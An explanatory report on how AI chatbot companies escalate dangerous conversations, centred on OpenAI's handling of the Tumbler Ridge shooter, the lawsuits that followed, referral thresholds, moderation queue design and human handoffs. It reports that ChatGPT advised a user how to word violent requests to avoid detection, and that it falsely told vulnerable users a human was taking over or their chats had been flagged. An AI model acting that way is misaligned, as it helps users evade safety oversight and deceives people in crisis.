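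The company making this calculation also has its own interests, which differ from everyone else's. A missed attack can bring lawsuits and terrible publicity, while a wrongly reported user may never find out who made the report. A company serving only its own interests could refer too few people before the lawsuits began and too many afterward, which is a good reason for someone else to set the ratio. When The Next Web published *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* in April 2026, Canada, where OpenAI's best-known miss occurred, had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

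### Tumbler Ridge: the ban and the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, the teenager from Tumbler Ridge, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers that the reviewers assessed whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, in O'Leary's words, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

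The Wall Street Journal's account of what happened inside the company is less certain. It relied on anonymous sources, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the account: about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed to the Journal that the company had suspended the account and that the activity had not met its threshold for a report, which is a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

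What Van Rootselaar described was as severe as it could be, so the decision depended on whether the threat was "credible", which roughly means likely, and "imminent". The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right in June that it was not imminent. The problem is partly the standard, which used imminence to decide *whether* to tell the police, although imminence is a better guide to how quickly to tell them. In the standard's favour, a distant threat leaves time for gentler measures. But the measure OpenAI chose, a ban, also made OpenAI lose track of her, because its system for spotting banned users who return missed her second account. Mother Jones reports that her conversations with ChatGPT about building and using firearms continued until February.

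On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the attack, until afterwards.

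Castanet reports that police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, which OpenAI probably did not know. A referral in June would have let the police consider the chats and the visits together, though they might still have had no grounds to act. This is an argument for referring at a lower probability than a company would need if it had to judge alone, because the police may know something more.

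In the letter, sent on 26 February, O'Leary conceded that under its revised criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which OpenAI's automated systems flag violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in a public letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

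### Tumbler Ridge in court

The first lawsuit came in March, when the mother of a badly injured 12-year-old sued in British Columbia. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reported seven federal suits filed in San Francisco in April. People who had been at the school filed another 30 in September, and the province and the local school district then also sued. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was asking a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits.

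The plaintiffs allege more than OpenAI has admitted. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and denied that public relations played any role. Both sides agree that OpenAI considered a referral and did not make one, but they dispute who decided and why.

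The suits also claim that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, was a defective product because OpenAI built it to accept and reinforce violent thoughts. The province adds that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from making a referral. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the privacy policy that applied in Canada in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

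In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November, it argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot and that the law on defective products does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. It also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties from a dangerous patient, since neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A judge could accept any of these arguments without deciding whether the judgment made in June was good.

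OpenAI's lawyers said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that average daily use fell from about 30 messages between January and October 2025 to about three from November. The lack of any mention is fair evidence that an attack on the school was hard to foresee, but it is also a reason not to require a named target when judging severity. The drop in use is weaker evidence, because a user who writes less gives moderators less to read but may be just as dangerous.

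정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean column on AI and law, notes that OpenAI set its own threshold for referrals, so the law may still have required a warning in a case that fell below it. A company that looks for dangerous conversations may also carry more responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to look. 정 rejects giving up detection and instead advises companies to fix in advance who decides on a referral and by what criteria, and to keep a tamper-proof record of the reasons and approvals.

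More of the evidence may soon be public. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat records in the lawsuits sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she turned down arguments based on the Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. She allowed OpenAI to black out instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and ordered the otherwise unredacted complaints onto the public record on 8 December. The two sides still had to propose redactions to the full chat logs. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is separately contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to provide documents.

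The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. It also did not resolve the questions that matter most for designing a review process, including how specific the June conversations were and who made the final decision.

### Target, means and timing

OpenAI changed its earlier criteria to allow for users who never reveal a target, means and timing. A test that required all three would miss most real cases, though O'Leary did not write that the old criteria were that strict. Suppose, for illustration, that each element appears independently in 40 per cent of the conversations of people who are planning an attack. All three would then appear in 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). The elements are probably not independent, since someone who is open about the target may be open about the weapon too. But even if all three always appeared together, the test would catch only 40 per cent of these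 conversations.

People can also leave a detail out on purpose. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar, on her second account, how to word violent requests so that OpenAI would not flag her again. She had apparently named a different target from the school she attacked. The magazine says OpenAI banned her first account over scenarios set in a "famous real-world mall". CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that the article did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. In a later instalment, the Mother Jones reporter wrote that he had reviewed material from her chat history.

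Loosening the test catches more real cases but also more harmless people. To see how many, assume (again with invented numbers) that detectors flag 1,000 people who are planning attacks and a million who are not, and that each element appears independently in 5 per cent of the harmless conversations.

| Elements mentioned | People planning an attack | Harmless people | Probability that the threat is real |
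|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 857,375 | 0.03% |
| One | 432 | 135,375 | 0.3% |
| Two | 288 | 7,125 | 3.9% |
| All three | 64 | 125 | 34% |

A company that refers only users who mention all three elements catches 64 planners and reports 125 harmless people. If it also refers users who mention two, it catches another 288 planners and reports another 7,125 harmless people, or about 25 for each planner. If a miss is 200 times worse than a false alarm, these extra referrals are worthwhile. They are still worthwhile if a referral prevents only one attack in four, because 3.9 per cent of this group are planners and the threshold would then be 2 per cent. Extending referrals to users who mention just one element adds about 313 harmless people for each planner, which is too many.

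A company that looks only at the average might mistakenly report everyone who mentions at least one element, because 0.55 per cent of them are planners, just above the 0.5 per cent threshold. But about 95 per cent of that group mentioned only one element, and the probability that any one of those people is a planner is below the threshold.

Moderators can do better than count elements because they can read the rest of the conversation. A user who names no target but has said goodbye to his friends may be more dangerous than one who names a target in a short story. OpenAI's flexible criteria allow that kind of judgment, but two moderators may then treat the same conversation differently, and an outsider will find it harder to tell whether either applied the rule correctly.

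New criteria also raise the question of what to do with old cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with experts on the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, reviewing accounts banned over violence in the previous year might have turned up Van Rootselaar's first account. OpenAI had her name and email address from that account, so it would not have needed to find her second one to make a referral. The Canadian government later asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

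### People reported by mistake

In the same article, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, said he expects the stricter approach to flag more users wrongly. He pointed to automated reporting of child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists, which have barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed. He said any such system has to distinguish between role-play, fantasy and serious intent, and will sometimes make mistakes.

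It is hard to tell how often this happens to ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that its 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". These referrals are separate from the requests OpenAI receives from governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Neither set of figures includes how many of the people referred were dangerous.

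OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, and Rijo describes the one about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

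The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of his freedom and access to his son. The arrest alone cannot show which is the case, because nobody would have been hurt whether the police interrupted a real plan or there never was one. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell from those records whether he raised the idea of violence himself or was responding to the chatbot.

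## How an escalation queue works

An *escalation queue* is the ordered list of alerts waiting for a moderator. Because alerts wait until someone is free, even a moderator who judges severity perfectly can reach a case too late. The queue needs rules for which alert comes next, who may work on it, and what happens if nobody opens it in time. These rules matter because even a good detector produces far more alerts than real cases.

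### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, of which 100 need urgent attention from a person. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the urgent ones, so it finds 90 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,900, or about 5,000 conversations. Moderators therefore receive about 5,090 alerts, of which only 1.8 per cent are urgent. At five minutes each, these alerts take about 424 hours to review, or 53 eight-hour shifts a day without a break.

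The precision is so low because only one in 10,000 conversations is urgent, a share called the *base rate*. Catching 99 per cent of urgent conversations instead of 90 would add only nine alerts a day. Halving the rate of false flags would remove about 2,500 alerts and save 208 hours of review.

A detector at an American telehealth provider did far better, mostly because of who its users were. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how it screened messages from mental-health patients to their clinicians. A filter first removed messages without a phrase from a list of crisis terms, and a statistical model scored the rest. In October 2022 the system screened 102,471 messages, about 0.55 per cent of which involved real crises, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. It caught 97.5 per cent of the crises,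 and 66 per cent of its alerts were real.

These figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 0.27 per cent of harmless messages, roughly half the 0.5 per cent in the example. The bigger difference is that crises were about 55 times as common among these patients. With the same error rates on the chatbot's million conversations, the system's precision would be about 3.5 per cent. A company choosing a detector should therefore ask for its error rates and work out the precision for its own users.

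If no user is in immediate danger, every alert in an escalation queue is a false alarm. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test of a Spring Health chatbot with 125 American adults. The researchers set the chatbot's safety classifier to high sensitivity because the product was new. Ten participants, or 8 per cent, triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours and found that nobody needed an urgent phone call. Five of the alerts were for self-harm, but those participants had written about things like panic attacks or feeling like a burden, and none had expressed suicidal thoughts.

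A typical participant had seven sessions. If that is close to the average, the classifier produced about one alert for every 90 sessions, roughly twice the rate in the worked example. Ten alerts in two weeks are easy to review, but 100,000 similar users would produce about 570 a day, which would take 48 hours of work to review.

The pilot is a poor guide to how many alerts would be real in ordinary use, because the researchers, who work for the developer, excluded anyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous fortnight. Even for similar users, ten alerts are so few that the true share needing a call could be as high as one in four. The pilot also could not test whether the classifier would catch someone who was suicidal.

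### A console for moderators

Most companies keep their moderation software private, but the non-profit ROOST publishes the code and manuals for two tools. Osprey is for detecting and investigating abuse, and Coop is for human review and enforcement. According to ROOST's *Osprey*, Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey against spam, bots and other abuse. It checks thousands of events a second, and analysts can write a new rule that takes effect within minutes. They can also search past events for patterns, which could help them spot a user who spreads a plan over several conversations.

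Moderators work through the alerts in Coop. Coop's manuals mostly describe posts, comments and profiles, so a chatbot company would have to define a conversation as a new type of item. The company would then write routing rules to send each alert to a queue. As ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement* explains, Coop checks these rules in order and uses the first that matches. Any alert that matches none goes to a default queue.

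The order of the rules can matter a great deal. Suppose a customer writes that he will kill himself if he doesn't get his refund. If the rule for refunds comes before the rule for self-harm, his message goes to the billing team. The rules for the most serious harms should come first. Somebody also needs to check the default queue often, because harms that nobody anticipated will probably end up there.

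The queue should combine repeated alerts about a user into one case. A user in crisis may trigger the detector with every message. If 12 alerts about him go to five moderators, each sees only some of them, and two moderators may contact him separately. Coop shows how many reports a job has received. For suspected child abuse material, Coop also gathers all of a user's images and videos into one job, according to ROOST's *Coop User Guide*, so that the company can send a single detailed report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases.

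Fuller reports would help NCMEC. ROOST notes in its roadmap for the second half of 2026 that more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports in 2024 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened. NCMEC also receives a large volume of reports, with OpenAI alone sending 126,597 in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day.

Merging alerts into one case can hide that the case is getting worse. If the first alert was for a gloomy remark and the twelfth was for a suicide plan, the combined case should take the severity of the twelfth and the arrival time of the first. A new alert should also reopen a case that a moderator has dismissed, because the moderator has not seen the later messages.

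**Claiming a case.** A moderator using Coop chooses a queue and presses "Start Reviewing". ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement* explains that Coop then opens the oldest job and loads the next one after each decision. An *exclusive lock* stops anyone else from claiming a job while a moderator has it, according to ROOST's *Architecture*. This prevents two moderators from making conflicting decisions on the same job, but they could still make conflicting decisions about a user whose alerts are in separate jobs.

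A moderator might claim an urgent case just before their laptop fails, leaving colleagues to assume that somebody is dealing with it. A *claim timeout* fixes this by returning the case to the queue after a period without activity. ROOST lists configurable timeouts among its current work on Coop. A timeout that is too short could send a second moderator to a user the first is still helping, so the console should warn the first moderator before it releases the case.

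An assigned case is more likely to go unread when one person can hold many at once. Airgentic, which sells software for customer-service chats, can automatically assign conversations to staff until each person has ten. According to Airgentic's *Desk settings*, these assignments do not expire when a conversation is idle. A customer could therefore be assigned to a worker who is busy with nine other people and has not read the customer's messages.

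**Skipping a case.** Coop's moderators can skip a job, and managers can download a list of the skipped ones. The list is worth reading because a job that several people have skipped may be a hard case that nobody wants. Some skips are sensible, such as when a moderator doesn't know the language.

Within each queue, Coop puts the oldest job first, regardless of severity. A company could create a separate queue for each severity tag and tell moderators to empty the critical queue first. But Coop loads each new job from the moderator's current queue, so someone working through routine alerts might not notice a critical one arriving in another queue. How much that matters depends on how long the routine work takes, which queueing theory can estimate.

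### What priority does to waiting times

Suppose one moderator receives ten alerts an hour at random times, and handling an alert takes five minutes on average. That is 50 minutes of work an hour, but alerts handled in order of arrival still wait 25 minutes on average before the moderator opens them. The wait builds up because alerts sometimes arrive in bunches, some cases take much longer than five minutes, and the moderator cannot save idle minutes from quiet spells for busy ones.

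To calculate the wait, let S be the average handling time and ρ the share of the time that the moderator is busy. Here S is 5 minutes and ρ is 50/60, or 5/6. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short cases and a few long ones, the average wait is:

ρS / (1 − ρ) = (5/6 × 5) / (1/6) = 25 minutes

Now suppose the moderator takes urgent alerts first but always finishes the current case before starting another. Let u be the share of the moderator's time that urgent alerts take up, and let R be the average time a new alert waits for the case in progress. The average waits are then:

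- Urgent alerts: R / (1 − u)
- Routine alerts: R / ((1 − u)(1 − ρ))

The moderator is busy when five out of six new alerts arrive. With exponential handling times, a case in progress will take another five minutes on average, however long it has already taken. R is therefore 5/6 × 5, or about 4.2 minutes. If software tags 10 per cent of alerts as urgent, u is 10 per cent of 5/6, or 1/12, and urgent alerts wait about 4.5 minutes. The table gives the results for different amounts of tagging.

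| Share of alerts tagged urgent | Average wait, urgent | Average wait, routine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 20% | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60% | 8.3 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 25 minutes | – |

The average wait across all alerts is 25 minutes in every row, so tagging changes which alerts wait longer without reducing the total wait. Tagging 10 per cent is still well worth doing, because urgent alerts wait about 20 minutes less than they would in order of arrival and routine ones wait only about two minutes more.

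The trade-off gets worse as the share of alerts tagged urgent grows. At 60 per cent, an urgent alert waits nearly twice as long as it would at 10 per cent, and an emergency mistakenly tagged routine waits 50 minutes, twice as long as it would with no tags.

Generous tagging leaves fewer emergencies in the routine group. Suppose one alert in ten is a real emergency. If software tags 10 per cent of alerts as urgent and catches 80 per cent of the emergencies, emergencies wait an average of 9.1 minutes, including those it misses. If it tags 60 per cent and catches 98 per cent, the average is about the same, at 9.2 minutes. If it tags 20 per cent and catches 95 per cent, the average falls to 6.3 minutes. The catch rates are invented, but they show why a company should accept some over-tagging and still keep the urgent group small.

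Letting urgent alerts interrupt routine cases would help too. With 10 per cent of alerts tagged urgent, the average wait for an urgent alert would fall from 4.5 minutes to about half a minute, while routine cases would take about half a minute longer to finish. These figures assume that moderators lose no time when they return to a half-read conversation, which is optimistic.

Adding a second moderator shortens the wait for everyone. When two moderators share one queue, the average wait falls from 25 minutes to about one minute. If each instead has a separate queue with half the alerts, the average is 3.6 minutes, because one moderator can be idle while the other has a backlog. A company that divides its alerts into specialist queues therefore accepts longer average waits, which may be worthwhile if specialists make better decisions.

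Real queues differ from the formula, which assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that urgent and routine cases take equally long, that each alert has its tag on arrival, and that the moderator never takes a break. News of a shooting could set off hundreds of alerts at once and make the waits much longer. But if every case took exactly five minutes, all the waits in the table would halve.

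When a moderator is nearly always busy, a small increase in handling time can also make waits much longer. If the average handling time rises from 5 minutes to 5.5, the wait goes from 25 minutes to about an hour when cases are handled in order of arrival. Adding a compulsory form that takes 30 seconds to fill in could therefore more than double the wait. At six minutes per case, the queue would keep growing until somebody helped.

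### Triage at crisis services

Crisis services offer the closest real tests of these ideas. Swaminathan and colleagues report that Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, used a model to move high-risk texters forward in the queue. Their median wait fell from eight minutes to three, and their 75th-percentile wait fell from 35 minutes to 11. Unless the service also added counsellors, the formula implies that other texters waited somewhat longer.

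The telehealth provider reported an even larger improvement. Before it introduced its detector, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. Afterwards, crisis specialists assessed flagged messages in a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average for chat messages and the second is a median for flagged ones, but the difference is too big for that to explain all of it.

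Priority ordering probably had little to do with this success. The detector produced roughly 780 alerts in the month, about one an hour, so specialists rarely had a queue. They usually assessed an alert within a minute after it appeared in their Slack channel. Most of the remaining delay, 8 to 11 minutes, came before the alert appeared. To respond even faster, the provider would have to speed up its software.

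*Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) gives a fuller account of a service whose moderators had more work than they could do. ReachOut, an Australian youth mental-health service, runs a forum where people aged 14 to 25 support one another. A classifier tagged each message green (could be left to the community), amber, red or crisis (somebody was at risk of harm). A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered.

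Before the system launched, moderators answered the easiest messages fastest. Among messages that received a moderator's reply, the median wait was 38 minutes for green messages and 2 hours 23 minutes for crisis messages. Replying to a person at risk takes more care, which may explain some of the gap, but moderators may also have put off the hard messages. After the launch and a training session, the median wait for crisis messages was 29 minutes.

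The system may not have caused that improvement. When Milne and colleagues adjusted for the number of active moderators and members, the system made a significant difference to reply times for green, amber and red messages but not for crisis ones. There were only 739 crisis messages in five years, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. The share that got a reply barely changed, from 80.6 to 81.6 per cent, and the best predictor of a reply was the number of moderators active at the time. This fits the formula, in which adding a moderator helps far more than improving the order of the queue.

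The study also could not measure how long crisis messages waited when the classifier made its worst mistake and tagged them green, because it grouped messages by the classifier's tags. It did not test whether the faster replies left young people better off, and Swaminathan and colleagues likewise left the effect on patients' health to later research.

### Time limits and ageing

Priority rules shorten the average wait for urgent alerts, but a single alert can still wait far too long. A time limit protects against this only if its expiry triggers an action, such as paging someone or reassigning the chat. On Airgentic's desk, a waiting chat turns amber after two minutes and red after five, but the colour change does neither. The desk does play a sound when a conversation needs attention, and Airgentic's *Human Handoff* explains that chats hidden by a filter still count towards the total in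 the alert banner. But if the only worker on duty has stepped away, nobody will see the card turn red.

Software for managing technical outages offers a better model. Rootly, for example, sends reminders as the deadline for a follow-up task approaches and notifies a manager if the team misses it. For a critical alert with a five-minute limit, a moderation console could call a second moderator after three minutes and the duty manager after five.

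The point from which a queue measures waiting time also matters. Airgentic measures a customer's wait from their last message and uses that wait to decide who has waited longest. Taken literally, this means that a customer who writes "is anyone there?" has their wait reset to zero and drops behind people who have waited quietly. That is a nuisance in customer service but could be dangerous in a safety queue, where a user may write more as their distress grows. A safety queue should measure the wait from the first unanswered alert.

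*Ageing* raises an alert's priority as it waits, so that a steady flow of urgent work doesn't leave routine alerts waiting forever. A simple way is to put the alert with the least time left before its limit first. In the four-level scale from the previous section, the limit is one day for a medium alert and one hour for a high alert. A medium alert that has waited 23 and a half hours has 30 minutes left, so it would go ahead of a high alert that has just arrived. That is reasonable, because a moderator can probably reach both in time.

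The rule fails when a team falls far behind. Every old alert is overdue, so a novelist's murder scene from last week would go ahead of a threat made a minute ago. Critical alerts should therefore always come first, and ageing should raise other alerts by no more than one level. If moderators still regularly miss the time limits for low alerts, the company needs more moderators or a detector that raises fewer false alarms.

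### Second review

Some decisions are serious enough to need a second person. Having two moderators check every alert in the million-conversation example would take 848 hours a day, so the company has to choose which decisions get a second check. The obvious candidates are actions that could badly harm a user if they are wrong. Coop lets managers hide actions in a queue, and its manual gives the example of hiding permanent bans from the moderators who sort alerts first. Those moderators can dismiss an alert or move it to another queue, where a more senior colleague can decide on a ban.

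A case that moves should keep its original arrival time, or it will go to the back of the queue. The second review must not delay the response to an emergency, so in a critical case it should come after the call to the police.

Wrong dismissals are much harder to find. If moderators mistakenly dismiss five of the day's 90 real alerts, those five are among about 5,000 dismissals. Rechecking a random 2 per cent of them would take more than eight hours a day and turn up a mistake about once every ten days. Rechecking dismissals that took only a few seconds or had a very high detector score would be more efficient.

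Managers can also measure mistakes with *golden sets*, which are cases on which experienced staff have already agreed the right answer. They mix these cases into the queue and count how many a moderator gets wrong. Twenty test emergencies hidden among real alerts would reveal more about wrong dismissals than thousands of random rechecks, as long as moderators cannot recognise them as tests. But the tests take time from real alerts, so managers should add them when the queue is short. ROOST plans to add golden sets, second reviews and automatic sampling to Coop after its current round of work.

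Users can request a second review by appealing a decision. In Coop, a moderator who didn't make the original decision hears the appeal. Appeals correct some wrongful bans, but they rarely correct wrongly dismissed alerts, because the person in danger usually doesn't know about the alert.

### When nobody is on duty

The waiting times given so far apply only when staff are working. Airgentic gives Monday to Friday, nine to five, as typical staffed hours, which cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. Outside staffed hours, the default setting is "AI Only", in which customers cannot reach a person and staff cannot intervene. The desk does not import public holidays, so if a manager forgets to enter one, such as Christmas Day, customers are left waiting for staff who are not working.

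Other products keep the conversation for later. In Freshdesk, a customer-service product, a company can set its AI agent to pass an out-of-hours chat to a worker or team and send the customer a preset message. Google Cloud's *After hour deflection for calls and chats* describes separate rules for when a contact centre is closed and when it is open but overloaded. Separate rules are useful because a user who is told that staff are busy may reasonably wait a few minutes, while one who is told that they are back on Monday knows to look for help elsewhere.

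None of these arrangements is good enough for a threat to life. An alert that arrives at 5:05 p.m. on a Friday would wait almost 64 hours for the desk to open. The chatbot can give the user a crisis number and say plainly that no one will read the conversation before Monday, but it cannot decide to call the user's parents or the police. A company that offers its chatbot all night therefore needs people who can handle critical alerts during those hours.

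Night cover does not need a full team. If the 5,090 daily alerts in the example arrived evenly, reviewing them all as they came in would keep about 18 moderators busy around the clock. If software tagged 10 per cent as urgent, two moderators could just about keep up with the urgent alerts, and three would have some time to spare. The other alerts could wait until morning. This makes tagging errors more serious at night, because an emergency tagged as routine would wait for hours instead of minutes.

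## Handing a conversation to a person

A moderator who opens an alert may decide that the AI should no longer deal with the user alone. The moderator then needs to arrange a *handoff*, which is complete only when a person has accepted responsibility for the conversation and reached the user. Leaving a message doesn't count as reaching the user, who may never see it.

A company can escalate or refer a case without a person joining the conversation. An escalated case may still be waiting for a senior colleague to open it, and the AI can keep answering a user whom the company has reported to the police. A company can also review a case without escalating it, referring it or having a person join the conversation. A woman suing OpenAI in California as Jane Doe says the company deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused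 of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, her lawsuit alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, and that OpenAI warned none of the people named in his chats. If she is right, people read the conversations, but nobody took them over or told anyone outside the company.

### Three handoffs that are not complete

A handoff requires a person to accept responsibility for the conversation, so an alert that nobody claims doesn't count. Until someone claims it, only the AI is available to answer the user, and some software stops it from answering. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, defines a handoff as making a worker the conversation's "first responder". Its AI agent cannot reply after that, even if the request is still waiting for a worker. Under this definition, a company could count a handoff even if nobody ever answered the customer.

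Zendesk also lets developers have the AI offer control to another system and stay active until it accepts. The other system could be software that no worker is monitoring, so a company should set it to accept only when a worker opens the conversation.

When a clinician accepts a case and phones the user but gets no answer, the console should show the case as "claimed, not reached" and remind the clinician to try again. The user may have gone back to the chatbot in the meantime, so the system should notify the chatbot that a clinician is trying to call.

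The most dangerous of these failures is telling a user that a person is coming when no moderator is on duty. No one has accepted the case, but the user now has a reason to stop looking for help elsewhere. Something similar appears to have happened to Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate who killed himself in Texas in July 2025. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report in *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready* that earlier that month, when he suggested that it was okay not to want to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it could not and that the message appeared automatically.

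On the night he died, after more than four hours of conversation, ChatGPT again promised to hand the conversation to a person. His parents' lawsuit says ChatGPT does not appear to offer such a feature. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists the false "handoff to a human" message among the lawsuit's claims.

ChatGPT made a similar false claim to Allan Brooks, a Canadian whose delusions it had reinforced. It repeatedly told him it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats, found that ChatGPT had no way to trigger a human review, Futurism reports.

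A company can prevent this by letting only the queue software announce that a person is coming, and only after it has checked who is on duty. SAP advises designers to confirm that a person is available before a handoff and otherwise to create a support ticket or schedule a callback. Zendesk, by contrast, sends its out-of-office message after the handoff, so a customer learns that the desk is closed only after the AI has stopped answering.

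### What the person needs to receive

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a wheel has come off her £180 pushchair and she wants a refund. After 60 messages, the conversation passes to a worker, who should receive six things.

| What should pass | In this conversation | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | All 60 messages and a photo of the broken axle | The worker asks her to explain the fault and send the photo again |
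| Short summary | Three sentences on the fault, the refund and what is left to do | The worker reads for ten minutes while she waits, or replies without reading |
| The user's aim | She needs a working pushchair before she flies on Friday | The worker approves a refund that takes five days, although her local branch could have exchanged the pushchair |
| Actions already taken | The agent has refunded £50 | The worker refunds the full £180, so the shop pays £230 |
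| Promises the AI made | A courier will collect the pushchair for free | The worker tells her to pay for the return postage |
| Reason for the alert | The wheel came off while her child was in the pushchair | The worker settles the refund, and nobody checks whether other pushchairs have the same fault |

A summary may record only that the user asked for a refund and omit what she was trying to achieve. The list of the AI's actions should come from the trace, because a model writing its own handoff note may include a refund that the payment system rejected. The worker also needs to know about any promises the AI made without authority, to honour them or explain why the shop will not.

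Commercial tools pass on some of this automatically. The handoff tool described by Twilio (2026), a communications company, sends the reason for the handoff, identifiers for the conversation and the customer's profile, and any other attributes the developer chooses. The worker can also see an AI-written summary. Twilio lists no separate field for promises or completed actions, so a developer would have to add one.

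Zendesk copies the conversation's recent history into the worker's ticket and lets the developer choose the message where that history begins. If it began at the customer's request for a person, the worker wouldn't see the messages before that request. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, by default opens a new conversation with a summary as an internal note and closes the original, according to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*.

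A company can also lose the customer while collecting this information. In *Fin closes conversations when handing them over*, a post on Intercom's forum, Cullinane complained that customers sometimes stopped replying while Fin was asking its handover questions. Fin then closed the conversation, and he never saw it. Intercom's support staff replied that he could set Fin to pass inactive customers to a worker. That would be a better default for any service where silence might mean the user is in trouble.

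### Returning the conversation to the AI

After the worker has arranged an exchange, the pushchair's owner may want to know when her local branch opens, and the AI can tell her that. In Asyntai's *Human Takeover*, the worker can press "Hand Back to AI" to have the AI answer her next message. The worker can also keep control and leave the page, but if they forget to come back, neither they nor the AI will reply to her.

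Other products return the conversation to the AI automatically. Botsify's *How to use LiveChat* says that the AI becomes active again after 30 minutes without a response. Converso's *Human handover* tells workers to close resolved chats so that the AI handles any new messages.

In Zendesk, the AI likewise returns only when the ticket closes, by default four days after a worker marks it as solved. A customer who comes back on the second day with a new question therefore rejoins the old conversation and has to wait for a person. Companies can shorten the delay or close tickets immediately.

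Some products don't let workers hand a conversation directly back to the AI. Insighto, which sells AI assistants for customer chats, says in its manual page *Human agents* that it has no "Return to AI" button. The conversation stays with the worker until it closes, although the worker can stop responding and let it "age out". BoldDesk does not let workers assign a conversation back to its AI agent after they have taken it over.

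Keeping a person in charge makes sense if the AI has just made a serious mistake, but in ordinary customer service it leaves workers answering questions about opening hours while other customers wait. Letting a conversation expire is worse, because the customer doesn't know that the worker has gone. A shop can solve that problem with a timer that returns the conversation to the AI after 30 minutes of silence, but this would be a poor choice for a user in crisis. If that user or the worker stops replying, the timer should alert another moderator before it brings back the AI.

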